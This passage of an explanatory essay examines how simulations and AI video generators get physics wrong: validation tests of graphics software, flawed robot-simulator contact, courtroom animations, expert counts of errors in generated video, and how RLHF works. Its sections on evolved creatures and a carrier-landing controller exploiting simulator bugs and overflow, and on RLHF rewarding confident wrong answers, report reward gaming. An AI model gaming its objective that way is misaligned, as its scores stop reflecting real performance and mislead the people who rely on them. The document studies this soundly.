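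Defenders of the mental engine theory can reply that the engine may leave rotation out, much as O'Sullivan and Dingliana's crudest solver did. But if defenders can add any shortcut that fits the data, no experiment can count against the theory. The collision rules are harder to reconcile with the theory, because an engine with imprecise measurements of speed and direction should combine the two, and people did not.

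Virtual reality offers another test because it can change the viewer's size. Falling objects should seem slow to a giant, for the same reason that huge things in films have to move slowly to look huge. In *The Plausibility Paradox for Resized Users in Virtual Environments* (2021), enlarged participants compared this accurate physics with "movie physics", in which objects fell at the speed they were used to. Several found the movie physics more natural. One participant reasoned correctly that objects should seem slower to a giant, but said the accurate version felt more like being underwater.

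## Where simulations that looked right gave wrong answers

The people in these experiments judged whether a motion looked natural, which is what matters in a film. Designers, robotics researchers and lawyers now use some of the same techniques to predict what will happen or to show what happened. In each case below, someone used a simulation for a purpose its original audience had never tested it for.

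### Testing graphics software against real rods and sheets

Designers have begun to use software from computer graphics to plan clothes, buildings and soft robots, partly because it is often free and easier to use than engineering packages. Researchers have also trained neural networks on simulated cloth to measure friction in real cloth. *Physical validation of simulators in Computer Graphics* (Romero, Ly and colleagues, 2021) examined whether 14 programs, most of them from computer graphics, were accurate enough for such work.

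Graphics researchers mostly judged simulation programs by eye, using standard scenes such as a cloth on a rotating ball. Some adjusted a program's settings until its output matched a real sample, but a program fitted to one sample may be wrong about the next. Numerical comparisons can expose errors that viewers overlook. *Quantitative Validation of Physically Based Deformable Models in Computer Graphics* (Banks, Hazel and Riley, 2018) scored simulations by how closely their whole motion followed a reference model. A rough model that still looked plausible scored lower than a more faithful one.

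Romero's team borrowed four experiments from physicists who study soft materials:

| Test | Set-up | What the program must predict |
|---|---|---|
| Cantilever | A straight rod or strip, clamped level at one end, droops under its own weight | How far it droops compared with how far it reaches |
| Bend-Twist | A naturally curly rod hangs from a clamp | Whether it stays in one plane or coils into three dimensions |
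| Lateral Buckling | A thin sheet stands on edge, clamped along one upright side | Whether it stays flat or buckles sideways |
| Stick-Slip | A clamped, springy strip presses down on a surface | When its tip starts to slide |

Each test has a master curve, a single graph that gives the right answer for many materials and sizes at once. For the cantilever, the shape depends only on the number

Γ = ρAgL³/(EI)

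ρ is the rod's density, A its cross-sectional area, g the strength of gravity and L the rod's length. E is the stiffness of the material, and I measures how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending. Γ therefore measures the rod's weight relative to its stiffness. Doubling the length multiplies Γ by eight, so a rod twice as long and made of a material eight times as stiff droops into the same shape, only larger.

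The master curve plots a rod's droop divided by its reach against Γ. For small Γ, this ratio is Γ/8. One of the team's rods was silicone rubber, about 4 millimetres thick. By the formula, a 5-centimetre length has a Γ of about 1.4 and droops about a sixth as far as it reaches. For a 10-centimetre length, Γ is about 11, and the rod droops much more steeply. The real rods followed the curve closely, but the team had used the same measurements to calculate the rubber's stiffness, so the experiment confirmed the curve's shape better than its position.

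The Stick-Slip curve is even more general, because it doesn't depend on the strip's material or length. As the strip bends, it pushes sideways on the surface as well as down. The tip slips when the sideways force divided by the downward force reaches the coefficient of friction, which is low for ice and high for sandpaper. If the coefficient is above about 0.36, the tip never slips, and the strip eventually lies flat against the surface.

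To pass a test, a program had to match the master curve over its full range to within about 5 per cent of the size of the plot. It also had to keep matching when the team used a finer mesh, a shorter time step or a stricter tolerance. This ruled out programs that were right only by luck at one setting. Speed was not a criterion, so a program could pass even if it was too slow for everyday use.

### A wrong factor in a popular cloth program

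The three graphics programs for rods, one of them designed for hair, passed both rod tests. All three had drawn on physicists' ideas from the start. The cloth programs did worse. Arcsim, a popular one, failed the cantilever test, in which a strip droops under its own weight, even though this is one of the simplest things cloth does.

Arcsim failed partly because its formula for the energy needed to bend a sheet had the wrong coefficient. Two groups had published versions of the formula in 2003 that differed by a constant factor, so they couldn't both be right. Arcsim used one of them, and Romero's team could switch it to the other by changing a coefficient from 1/4 to 3. When the team tried both versions in another program, LibShell, only the one that Arcsim did not use matched the master curve. The correction brought Arcsim's results closer to the curve, but they stayed scattered and slightly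 too low, even with a finer mesh. Arcsim still failed, and the team did not find out why.

An artist could use the wrong factor for years without noticing, because artists adjust stiffness by eye until the cloth looks right, which cancels the error. But a designer who enters the measured stiffness of a real fabric will get the wrong droop.

Fitting a simulation's parameters can hide an error only within the range of the fit. Projective Dynamics is a fast method whose stiffness settings are not physical quantities. After Romero and colleagues fitted its resistance to bending, it gave fairly good results for Γ between 0.1 and 500, but its results drifted away from the curve at larger values, which describe longer or floppier strips.

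Most of the friction solvers failed too. One common shortcut makes friction proportional to sliding speed, so it has no threshold at which a resting object starts to slip. Another widely used method, by Bridson and Harmon, has such a threshold, but objects consistently stick past the point where they should slide. A newer, faster method gave correct results only for friction coefficients up to about 0.25. So-Bogus, the only graphics solver that passed, needed time steps of half a millisecond, or more than 80 per frame of film. It also passed inside the cloth program Argus, but only after the team turned off a feature that refines the mesh during the simulation.

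### When the engineering package failed

Abaqus, a widely used commercial engineering package, failed two of the four tests. In the Bend-Twist test, which all three graphics rod programs passed, it gave wrong answers near the boundary between flat and coiled shapes. Romero and colleagues spent days on it and used up to 785 elements for one rod, while one of the graphics programs needed about 25. In the Lateral Buckling test, which LibShell passed, Abaqus could not compute the starting position for sheets wider than about a fifth of their length.

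This does not show that graphics software is generally more accurate, because the master curve for Lateral Buckling also came from Abaqus. The team had produced it with a different kind of analysis, which finds the buckling point directly. Abaqus could therefore find the right answer with one kind of analysis but not the other. The team couldn't inspect its closed source code, though two members trained on the package for several weeks and consulted more experienced colleagues.

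The team had also helped write several of the programs that passed, including So-Bogus and two of the rod programs. They acknowledged that researchers can unconsciously try harder with their own code, but they also reported failures for two of their own programs, one for ribbons and one for friction. Their strict rule makes an undeserved pass unlikely, but a program may have failed because they missed a setting.

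Passing a test also shows only that a program gets right what the test measured, and all four tests concern slow, settled shapes. In *Accurate contact detection for the predictive simulation of fibre assemblies*, Hohnadel, Crespel and colleagues later coupled one of the successful rod programs with So-Bogus and measured forces instead of shapes. When they simulated a rod bending over supports, the contact force made sudden jumps that had no physical cause. The jumps occurred because the program bent the rod into smooth curves but treated it as a chain of straight segments when checking for contact. They disappeared when the program used more accurate curves to detect contact. The same shortcut changed the force on a comb pulled through simulated hair, which an animator would have no reason to check but a comb designer would need to know.

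### What an optimiser finds in approximate physics

Romero's team chose its tests in advance. An optimiser, a program that searches for whatever scores best, tries many more situations and so tends to find any error in the physics that raises the score.

In 1994 the computer graphics artist Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks. His program simulated many creatures, measured how well each one swam, walked or jumped, and bred from the best with small random changes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how some of these creatures exploited errors in the simulation. The program at first calculated the swimmers' movement with Euler's method, which adds energy to oscillating objects. Some swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the errors drove them through the water at impossible speeds.

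The spring described earlier shows why quick twitching raised a creature's score. With one step per film frame, the spring gained 17 per cent in energy at each step. If it oscillated twice as fast, it would gain 69 per cent per step. The program therefore bred from creatures that twitched faster. Sims replaced Euler's method with a more accurate one that shortens its steps when the estimated error grows.

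Sims's jumping creatures evolved to exploit an error in the collision code. They could throw themselves into the air by knocking the corners of two body parts together in a certain way. Sims's page *Evolved Virtual Creatures* links to a reel of outtakes with some of the cheats.

In a later project, evolved soft robots exploited a shortcut meant to save computing time. The simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, on the assumption that small bodies would be more stable. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, and their undersides sank into the ground during the long steps before the solver detected a collision. The solver then pushed them out hard enough to send them vibrating across the floor. To stop this, the researchers set a minimum body size, increased the damping at the ground and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

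In 1997 the researcher Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the cable that stops aircraft when they land on a carrier. The controller almost immediately got near-perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. It had evolved to apply a force so large that the number no longer fitted in the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, so the program scored the landing as perfectly gentle.

Some surprises came from a badly chosen goal rather than bad physics. When Sims rewarded creatures for their average speed over the ground, some grew tall and fell over. A real tower would fall too, so a more accurate solver would not have helped.

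Searching for high scores finds errors that ordinary viewing misses. Suppose an error makes one creature in 10,000 faster. Someone who watches 50 random creatures has about a 0.5% chance of seeing that creature, but a program that ranks all 10,000 by speed will put it at or near the top and breed from it. This selection can make a rare error common within a few generations. The same kind of selection operates when developers train AI on human approval.

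Lehman and colleagues' collection does not show how often this happens, because they asked researchers for surprising stories and picked the best of about 90 submissions. But the same pattern appears in simulators that different people wrote for different purposes, including a game in which evolved robots learned to wiggle up vertical walls because of a little-known bug in the engine.

### Robots and contact errors

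Researchers now train and test many robots in simulation, often with software that grew out of entertainment. According to *ComFree-Sim* (2026), the early physics engines ODE, Bullet and PhysX were mainly for animation and games and prioritized visually plausible motion over accurate contact. PhysX now runs inside Isaac Sim, a widely used robotics simulator. *From Compliant to Rigid Contact Simulation* (2024) explains that graphics mainly needs motion that looks consistent, while robotics needs contact physics as close to reality as possible.

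*CLASH* (2026) describes two common shortcuts. Real friction can resist sliding equally in every direction, so the possible friction forces fill a circle. Some engines replace the circle with a polygon, which is easier to compute with but can make friction point the wrong way. If the polygon is a square with its corners on the circle, friction is also up to 29 per cent too weak in some directions. Other engines let objects sink into each other slightly and push them apart with a spring-like force.

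These errors matter only for some tasks. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a soft contact can describe a rubber fingertip better than a rigid one. But when a robot must fit a part into a tight hole, a soft simulated part may slide in where a real one would jam. Researchers often can't tell how large the errors are, because the makers of robot simulators seldom report them. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that the word "penetration" does not appear in the paper that introduced Isaac Gym, another simulator based on PhysX.

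In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (October 2026), Zhou, Wu and colleagues at Tsinghua University measured how such errors change test results. They recorded every time step while AI models controlled simulated robots in standard tests. In one test, a model called LingBot-VA put a drinks can in a basket and let go. Within a single 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, though the robot wasn't touching it. The can flew out, and the test recorded a failure by the robot.

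The team traced the fault to a fixed threshold in PhysX, below which the engine treated triangles as having no area when it computed the distance between two objects. The threshold works out at about 1.7 square centimetres, larger than some of the pieces that make up the basket's thin wall. The engine therefore calculated that the can and the wall overlapped by about 21.5 millimetres, when they were typically about 15 millimetres apart. It then tried to remove the whole overlap in one 4-millisecond step, which takes a speed of 5.4 metres per second. In some cases the can left much faster.

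Such a threshold may do little harm in a game full of crates and cars, where few parts are that small. A later version of PhysX reduced it to less than a tenth of a square millimetre. With the smaller value, all 20 false contacts that the researchers rechecked disappeared, and four real ones remained.

To test whether the fault had changed the results, Zhou and colleagues replayed the recorded movements exactly but limited how fast the engine could push the can away. In five tasks involving baskets or bowls, LingBot-VA had failed 44 times, and 40 of those failures included a false ejection. With the limit, 21 of the 40 became successes. The fault had also sometimes helped the robot, for example when a can flew up and landed back in the basket, so 10 of 19 successes became failures. Overall, the success rate rose from 83.1 to 87.3 per cent. The limit changed none of the results in 133 recordings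 without an ejection.

The researchers then repaired the engine and ran new tests. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 attempts at the five tasks, up from 89. On 39 other tasks, the repair made almost no difference, with 719 successes out of 780 instead of 721. The fault therefore distorted the results only for a particular kind of object, but it still affected which model looked best. Of five models, HyVLA came first with the faulty engine, but with the repaired engine the five ranked in the same order as on a real robot. Some of the gaps between the models were small enough to be chance.

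Other simulators had smaller problems. MuJoCo, an engine designed for robotics, removes overlaps gradually. The team found such errors in 2 of 400 attempts in one set of tests and 5 of 300 in another, all at much lower speeds. In one set, about a third of the scenes also started with objects partly inside the floor or table. The engine pushed them out before the robot moved, and the robot did about as well in those scenes as in the rest.

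These experiments used robots that had already finished training, so they show errors in the scores and not in what the robots learned. *Physical AI* warns that training by trial and error can favour behaviour that exploits numerical errors, as Sims's creatures did, but Zhou's team did not test this.

### Animations in court

American courts distinguish between a computer animation, which illustrates a witness's testimony, and a computer simulation, which calculates what happened from data and physical laws. How carefully a court checks the physics depends on which one is offered as evidence.

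In *People v. Duenas*, a 2012 murder case, the California Supreme Court explained when courts can admit simulations and animations. A simulation is evidence in its own right, and if it depends on a new scientific technique, the party offering it must first show that scientists in the field generally accept that technique. An animation illustrates other evidence, as a chart or diagram does, and the court can admit it if it represents that evidence fairly and accurately.

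In that case, prosecutors showed jurors a four-minute animation of the shooting of a sheriff's deputy. It consisted mostly of still images, with red lines for the paths of the bullets, and placed the gunman at the seven spots where police had found shell casings. The defence objected that he might have fired from somewhere else. Casings can bounce, and the people who tried to save the deputy might have kicked some of them.

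The court upheld the use of the animation, holding that it had to match the experts' opinion about the shooting but did not have to show the shooting itself "with indisputable accuracy". The trial judge had told jurors that the animation was not a film of what happened. An animation can meet this standard and still show something that never occurred, if the experts are wrong. In *People v. Hood*, an earlier California case, the prosecution and the defence each introduced an animation of the same shooting.

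The distinction is harder to apply to modern software, because a physics solver can produce the pictures for an animation. Glover, Patel and Yu (2025) note in *How New Rule On Illustrative Aids Is Faring In Federal Courts* that lawyers increasingly use computer simulations as aids for explaining a case. *Rule 107* of the Federal Rules of Evidence has set standards for such aids since December 2024. An aid is not evidence, and jurors may not take it into their deliberations unless all parties agree or the court finds a good reason. North Dakota adopted a similar rule in March 2026. These rules limit how jurors can use a picture, but jurors may still remember it. A separate opinion in *Commonwealth v. Serge*, a Pennsylvania murder case, urged judges to pay close attention to an animation's potential for prejudice.

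Suppose a man has fallen 20 metres from a roof, and a jury must decide whether he slipped or jumped. The fall takes about two seconds. If he slipped off at half a metre per second, he would land about a metre from the wall, and if he took a running jump at 3 metres per second, he would land about 6 metres away. An accurate animation could help jurors see which explanation fits the measured distance. But if the body lay 6 metres out, an animator could still draw a man who slips and drifts that far, and jurors might not notice that the animated fall is physically impossible.

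Jurors may be able to check some animations better than others. Most people know from experience how cars move, so they could compare an animation of a car accident with what they have seen. Few people have the experience to do the same for a plane crash.

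## How often AI-generated video breaks physics, and who notices

Unlike a physics simulation, a video generator has no solver or equations of motion to inspect. It has learned from recordings what moving things usually look like, so researchers have to judge its physics from the videos it makes.

### Learning motion from recordings

Most current video generators are diffusion models, which learn by repairing damaged video. Training repeats four steps an enormous number of times:

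1. Take a real clip and its written description.
2. Mix the clip with random noise.
3. Have the network estimate the noise from the mixture and the description.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the actual noise.

In one common version, the mixture is (1 − t) × clip + t × noise, where t is a random number between zero and one. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.8, the noise there is −0.2 and t is one half, the network sees 0.3. If it guesses that the noise was zero, its squared error is 0.04. (In practice, most generators work on a compressed version of the video instead of on pixels.)

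To make a new video, the generator starts with pure noise and applies this repair repeatedly, guided by the user's prompt. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, Sora's developers explain that this process generates the whole clip at once, which keeps the quality from drifting over time.

Nothing in step 4 refers to mass or momentum. Stam's fluid solver removes divergence at every time step, so its water can't pile up or vanish. A video generator's training error has no term that compares the amount of water in a glass at the start and end of a clip. Small objects also contribute little to the error. A ball 20 pixels wide fills about one pixel in 3,000 of a 1280 × 720 frame, so a network can get the ball's path wrong and still have a low error over the whole frame.

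Training rewards correct physics indirectly. Real recordings obey physical laws, so a network that matched them perfectly would too. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) sets out both sides of the resulting debate. Optimists argue that a network can't predict how a video continues without learning how things fall and flow. Sceptics reply that a network trained only on recordings can't act on objects and observe the results, so it may learn common patterns instead of causes. In the paper's tests, the video generator Lumiere received a video of a red pool table and immediately turned the table green, presumably because most pool tables in its training data were green.

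The choice of training video also matters. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physion-Eval* that internet video has plenty of familiar movements and cinematic edits but few clear views of the interactions that would teach a network physics.

### The basketball that teleports

OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) calls earlier video generators "overoptimistic" because they "morph objects and deform reality to successfully execute upon a text prompt", a fault that looks rather like art direction. If a basketball player misses a shot in one of their videos, the ball may jump to the hoop anyway. OpenAI says that in Sora 2 a missed ball rebounds off the backboard. It acknowledges that the model still makes plenty of mistakes, but gives no measurements.

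Film-makers also change physics to get the result they want, but they choose where to do it. An effects artist who needs a basketball to go in can search for a throw that scores, or add a force to steer the ball and check whether the change is noticeable. Either way, the artist knows what is false about the shot. When a user asks a video generator for a basketball game, the ball may teleport without the user having requested it, and the user may not notice without watching closely.

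Researchers have to score the result and the physics separately to catch videos that reach the right result through impossible physics. In *PhysicsLENS* (2026), annotators rate the visible physics from 1 to 4 and record separately whether the video completes the task. A video of a ball teleporting to its target would be marked as completing the task but get a poor physics rating.

### What ninety experts found

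Zhang and colleagues published the most detailed search for errors in March 2026. They collected 1,734 real third-person clips covering 17 physical phenomena, and 752 first-person clips of people working in kitchens. They gave five generators the opening frame and a caption of each clip, and the generators produced their own versions.

Ninety annotators with science or engineering degrees then looked for physics violations. Two examined each video independently, and a more senior annotator settled their disagreements. For each error, they recorded the time to a tenth of a second, the type, a severity from 1 to 5 and an explanation.

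| Generator | Third-person videos with an error | First-person videos with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.5 | 73.8% | 96.4% |
| Sora 2 | 79.2% | 96.6% |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 79.4% | 97.5% |
| Wan 2.2 | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 93.1% | 92.0% |
| All five | 83.3% | 93.5% |

Third-person videos averaged 1.28 errors each, and first-person videos averaged 1.56. In both views, the annotators often found objects whose texture or fine structure changed between frames for no reason. They also often saw materials behave wrongly in third-person videos, and objects appear, vanish or turn into something else in first-person ones. In one clip, a block of ice sprayed water without a cause and then grew as it melted, which violates conservation of mass.

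The generators did well with flames and sunsets, where a roughly right pattern is enough, but badly with permanent changes. Dropped plates stayed intact, cut food merged again, and an object crushed in a hydraulic press partly recovered its shape.

The team chose scenes with clear physical interactions, so these percentages do not apply to generated video in general. The annotators could also replay each clip in slow motion, and they counted flickering textures as errors along with growing ice. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the same experts found "errors" in real clips, which would show how many of the 83.3 per cent were false alarms. The figures count errors of any size, so they are not comparable with the acceptance thresholds for collisions.

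### What untrained viewers noticed

A separate test measured whether untrained viewers would notice such errors. The team picked generated clips with clear physical faults, mixed them with an equal number of real clips, and showed them to 16 people, who called a clip realistic if they saw no clear fault. The viewers made over 12,000 judgments, and nobody saw both the real and the generated version of the same scene.

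The resulting score, J, is the percentage of real clips that viewers judged realistic minus the percentage of generated clips they judged realistic. A viewer answering at random would score about zero, and a perfect viewer would score 100 because every generated clip had a clear fault.

Viewers accepted a larger share of real clips than of faulty ones. Depending on the generator, the gap was 25 to 37 percentage points for third-person clips and 48 to 62 for first-person ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that untrained people detect the faults reliably, but that seems too strong for the third-person clips. If viewers accepted 90 per cent of the real clips, a 25-point gap means that they also accepted 65 per cent of the faulty ones. These viewers were also looking for faults, unlike a cinema audience.

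Viewers noticed errors more often when events changed quickly. In third-person clips, they were better at spotting errors in the movement of rigid objects and the bending of soft ones than errors involving light or heat. This agrees with the earlier experiments in which people overlooked inconsistent lighting. The team suggests that first-person clips had noticeable errors more often because generators have been trained on less footage of that kind and must also account for a moving camera.

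### Three other ways to score physics

Three later studies scored the physics in generated video in different ways. *PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) relied on ratings from many people. *PhyMetric* (Meng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used AI judges, which can take in images as well as text, to answer specific questions about each scene. *PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) mostly used software that measures the motion.

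| Study | Generators tested | How it scored a video | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, May 2026 | Veo 3.1, two sizes of Wan 2.2, OmniWeaving, two sizes of Cosmos-Predict2.5, LTX-2 and LTX-2.3 | People rated two to four physical laws and three general qualities from 1 to 5 | 3.28 out of 5 overall |
| Meng and colleagues, October 2026 | CogVideoX-5B, Wan 2.1, Wan 2.2, Cosmos-7B | AI judges answered eight yes-or-no questions | 72.8% correct, where guessing gives 50% |
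| Chen and colleagues, October 2026 | Seedance 2.5, MiniMax H3, LingBot-Video, SANA-Video 2.0, Wan 2.1, Wan 2.2 | Software measured positions, speeds and other quantities, with an AI judge for the rest | 30 out of 100 for mechanics and conservation laws |

Lin and colleagues recruited 459 annotators and kept the 352 who passed checks for careless answers. The ratings were stable, with two random halves of the annotators ranking the eight generators in nearly the same order. Across all the generators, solid objects averaged 2.79, fluids 3.08 and light 3.24. The ratings alone don't establish whether generators are better at light or people are worse at spotting mistakes in it.

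The prompts also stated the outcome. For example, "A ball rolls across a table" was changed to say that the ball rolls to the edge and falls off. This gives annotators something definite to check, but it tests whether a generator can convincingly show a result specified in the prompt, not whether it can predict that result.

Meng and colleagues wrote separate questions for each of 1,115 scenes. For a knife cutting a tomato, the judge decides whether the knife touches the tomato and whether the tomato comes apart. The four generators did best on the number of objects, with about 90 per cent of answers correct, and worst on appearance, with 66 per cent. All four are open models, and none is among the newest.

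Chen and colleagues came closest to checking a video as an engineer would. Their software finds and tracks each object, estimates its distance and orientation, and compares quantities such as momentum and energy with what the laws of physics require. Working from text, Seedance 2.5 scored 92.2 for following the prompt but only 30.0 for mechanics and conservation laws, on which the other five models scored between 18.7 and 25.3. The researchers set by hand the thresholds that turn a measured error into a score, so a score of 30 does not mean that 30 per cent of the videos obeyed the laws. Any check of momentum also depends on assumptions about mass, which a video doesn't show.

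OpenAI has complained that video generators are overoptimistic, meaning that they distort reality to satisfy a prompt. One comparison using MiniMax H3 showed a similar pattern. When the model received a starting picture as well as text, its score for following the prompt rose from 88.0 to 92.8, but its score for mechanics fell from 25.3 to 20.1.

Some version of Wan 2.2 appears in all four studies, and its results vary so much with the method that calling a generator "good at physics" means little without naming the test. It tied for first place with Veo 3.1 in people's ratings and narrowly led the yes-or-no test. But the Physion-Eval experts found errors in 90.3 per cent of its third-person videos, and it came second to last in mechanics when Chen and colleagues generated videos from text.

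Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax H3 are the newest generators in these studies, and only Chen and colleagues tested them. There is no expert count of the two generators' errors to compare with the figures from March. Sora 2 is no longer a current example because OpenAI withdrew the Sora product in April 2026.

### AI judges of physical realism

Human annotation is slow, so developers would like to use AI judges instead. On the clips shown to the 16 untrained viewers, the best of ten AI judges had gaps of only 19 points in third-person view and 10 in first-person view. Gemini 3.0 Pro passed more than 74 per cent of the faulty third-person clips and 90 per cent of the first-person ones.

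Showing the judges more frames hardly helped. On clips from Kling 2.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro's gap fell from 13.7 points to 8.1 when Zhang and colleagues showed it ten frames per second instead of one. Letting two other judges reason at length changed their gaps by two points or less. The team suspects the judges never detect the brief visual details that reveal a fault, so they have nothing useful to reason about. When asked what was wrong with the melting ice, Gemini 3.1 Pro attributed the fault to a shadow that wasn't there.

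AI judges can also be too strict. People rated a Veo 3.1 video of a teapot turning in front of a mirror 4.4 out of 5, but Gemini 3.1 Pro rated it 2.2. Gemini's explanation was that the reflected spout pointed away from the mirror when the real one pointed towards it, which would break the laws of reflection. But people gave the reflection 4.7 out of 5, and Lin and colleagues conclude that Gemini misread a physically plausible scene.

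Lin and colleagues compared each judge's average scores with people's averages. Gemini 3.1 Pro was off by 16.6 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 by 13.1 per cent. PhyJudge-9B, a much smaller judge, was off by 3.3 per cent after training on human ratings of videos from the other seven generators. However, averages can hide mistakes. If people give two videos a 2 and a 4 and the judge gives them a 4 and a 2, the averages match even though both of the judge's scores are wrong.

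Correlation with individual human ratings is a stricter test. Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.84 for their physical measurements but only 0.14 for an AI judge scoring the same qualities. The judge gave top marks 73.7 per cent of the time, so its scores barely distinguished good videos from bad. The human raters had first learned how the study defined each quality, so the comparison may slightly favour the measurements.

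More specific questions might help AI judges, but the drop in accuracy without them is weak evidence of this. When Meng and colleagues replaced their detailed questions with "Is this video physically plausible?", the judges' accuracy fell from between 63 and 74 per cent to just under 50. Such a fall was almost inevitable because the correct answer is "yes" for half of the detailed questions and "no" for the other half, so a judge that gives one verdict per video will match about half of them, however good the verdict is. Correlation with human scores is more informative, and those results were mixed. GPT-5.4's correlation was 0.25 with the detailed questions and background notes on the physics, and 0.12 with the general question alone. Qwen3.5-9B's was 0.20 and 0.19.

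A program that doesn't use language did far better on a related task. Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, ran each frame through a network that turns images into lists of numbers, then measured the geometry of the path those numbers trace during the video. This method identified the implausible videos with 98.3 per cent accuracy in one standard collection and 93.3 per cent in another, where GPT-4o and Gemini were close to chance. More capable AI models have come out since the judges in these studies were chosen, and they may detect more errors.

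### Do realistic videos have better physics?

Motamed and colleagues built a benchmark called Physics-IQ to test whether generators that make better-looking video also get the physics right more often. If they do, a viewer's impression would be a fair guide to both. The researchers filmed 66 events, such as a row of dominoes falling with a rubber duck standing in the middle. They gave each generator the start of the film, or a single frame, and had it generate the next five seconds. A program then compared the result with the real footage.

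Most of the score depends on where and when things move. To score location, the program divides the area where both videos show movement by the area where either does. If a real ball and a generated ball each cross 1,000 pixels and share 500 of them, the overlap is 500/1,500, or 0.33. Real events don't repeat exactly, so the team filmed everything twice. Two real takes overlapped by 0.68 on average, and the researchers scaled the final score so that a second real take would get 100.

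VideoPoet had the highest physics score of the eight model variants, at 29.5. To measure realism, the researchers showed Gemini 1.5 Pro a real and a generated video and asked which was generated. The original Sora ranked as the most realistic because Gemini was right only 55.6 per cent of the time, close to guessing, but it had the lowest physics score, at 10.0. Across the eight variants, the correlation between realism and physics was −0.46, which was not statistically significant.

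This result is too weak to show that realism and physics are unrelated, though it is often cited as doing so. With only eight variants, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.4. Realism was judged by an AI model rather than by people, and the model's explanations were often wrong. Sora also lost points for cutting to new camera angles, which didn't follow the instructions but is physically possible.

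Later work confirms that camera movement and wording affect the scores. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found that about a third of the prompts were unclear and that many of the real films contained stray movements unrelated to the experiment. They corrected both and tested six generators. Grok Imagine Video came first with 34.8, followed by HunyuanVideo 1.5 with 33.4 and Wan 2.2 with 32.2, while Sora 2 scored 26.5. On the original scoring, better prompts alone raised Sora 2's score from 12.7 to 25.3, largely by keeping the camera still. With the original prompts, Sora 2 had scored 42.8 in a single run in October 2025, and Rädsch and colleagues do not explain why it did so much worse by April 2026.

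Chen and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with realism, but their scores allow a rough check on newer generators. Ranking the six generators by picture quality and by mechanics gives a correlation of 0.14 for videos made from text and 0.49 for those made from a starting picture. Six generators are too few to be conclusive, but Seedance 2.5 came first on both measures in both cases, so this time the best-looking generator was not the worst at physics. It still scored no more than 30 out of 100 for mechanics, so its motion is not reliable enough to use as a prediction.

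A single video may not show the best a generator can do. Internò and colleagues used MAGI-1 to generate several continuations of each Physics-IQ scene, then picked one using their geometric measure. This raised MAGI-1's score from 50.0 to 64.5 without further training.

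## Training AI on human approval of its outputs

Internò's team got better videos from MAGI-1 by generating several and keeping the best, without changing the generator. Developers can also retrain a generator to make more of what people prefer. They use this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), on chatbots as well as video generators. It starts with the kind of votes that Um and colleagues collected on simulated water, but uses them to change what the program produces next.

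### From votes to a trained generator

The usual procedure has three stages:

1. Collect preference data. People see two outputs for the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. Fit a reward model, a neural network that gives each output a score, so that the scores predict people's choices.
3. Train the generator to produce outputs with high scores, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point.

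*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that the first two stages could work with modern neural networks and little human time. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence task description, then compared pairs of clips of simulated robots or Atari games. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. The program kept sending them new clips as the robots improved.

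OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes teaching a one-legged robot to do backflips using about 900 human judgments. These took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours. Nobody could have judged all of that practice, so the reward model scored most of it instead.

Christiano's team fitted the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula described earlier, except that a network computes the scores and can therefore score clips that nobody has judged. The penalty for each pair is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the choice the person made. The penalty is 0.11 if p was 0.9 and 2.3 if p was 0.1. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because raters make some mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

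Their robots began with random movements, so there was no earlier behaviour worth preserving. A language model or video generator already works fairly well before preference training, and developers want to keep most of what it can do. They usually train it to make this quantity as large as possible:

J = E[r(x, y)] − β E[ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))]

- x is a prompt and y is an output.
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score.
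- π(y|x) is the probability that the generator now produces y when given x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability before this training.
- E means the average over prompts and the generator's current outputs.
- β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the original generator.

The weight β works like λ in the smoke-control objective, where a larger value kept the invented winds gentle. The weight also limits how far the generator's outputs can move from the kind that people have judged, because a reward model's scores are less reliable on other kinds.

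The generator that maximises J has a simple form. It makes each output in proportion to

π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

If one output scores higher than another by d, training multiplies its odds against the other by e^(d/β), which can make the generator strongly favour an output that raters only slightly prefer. Suppose raters see two equally wrong answers and choose the more confident one 55 per cent of the time. The difference in score is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If the generator gave the two answers equally often before training, it will afterwards give the confident one about 7 times as often as the other when β is 0.1, and about 55 times as often when β is 0.05.

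In practice, training rarely reaches this optimum, but it moves towards it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims for the same optimum without a separate reward model by training the generator directly on the preference pairs.

### Why approval can rise without correctness

If raters can't tell a right output from a wrong one, they will choose each about half the time. The scores that best fit those choices are equal, so the reward model doesn't steer the generator toward the right output. The reward model might still score the right output higher if it has learned a useful pattern from easier pairs, where raters could tell the difference, but the procedure doesn't ensure this.

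A reward model can also be a worse judge than the people it imitates. *WorldPhy* (2026), a study of generated robot videos, compared several automatic judges with human preferences. One of them, VideoCon-Physics, matched the human preference on 26 of 50 pairs.

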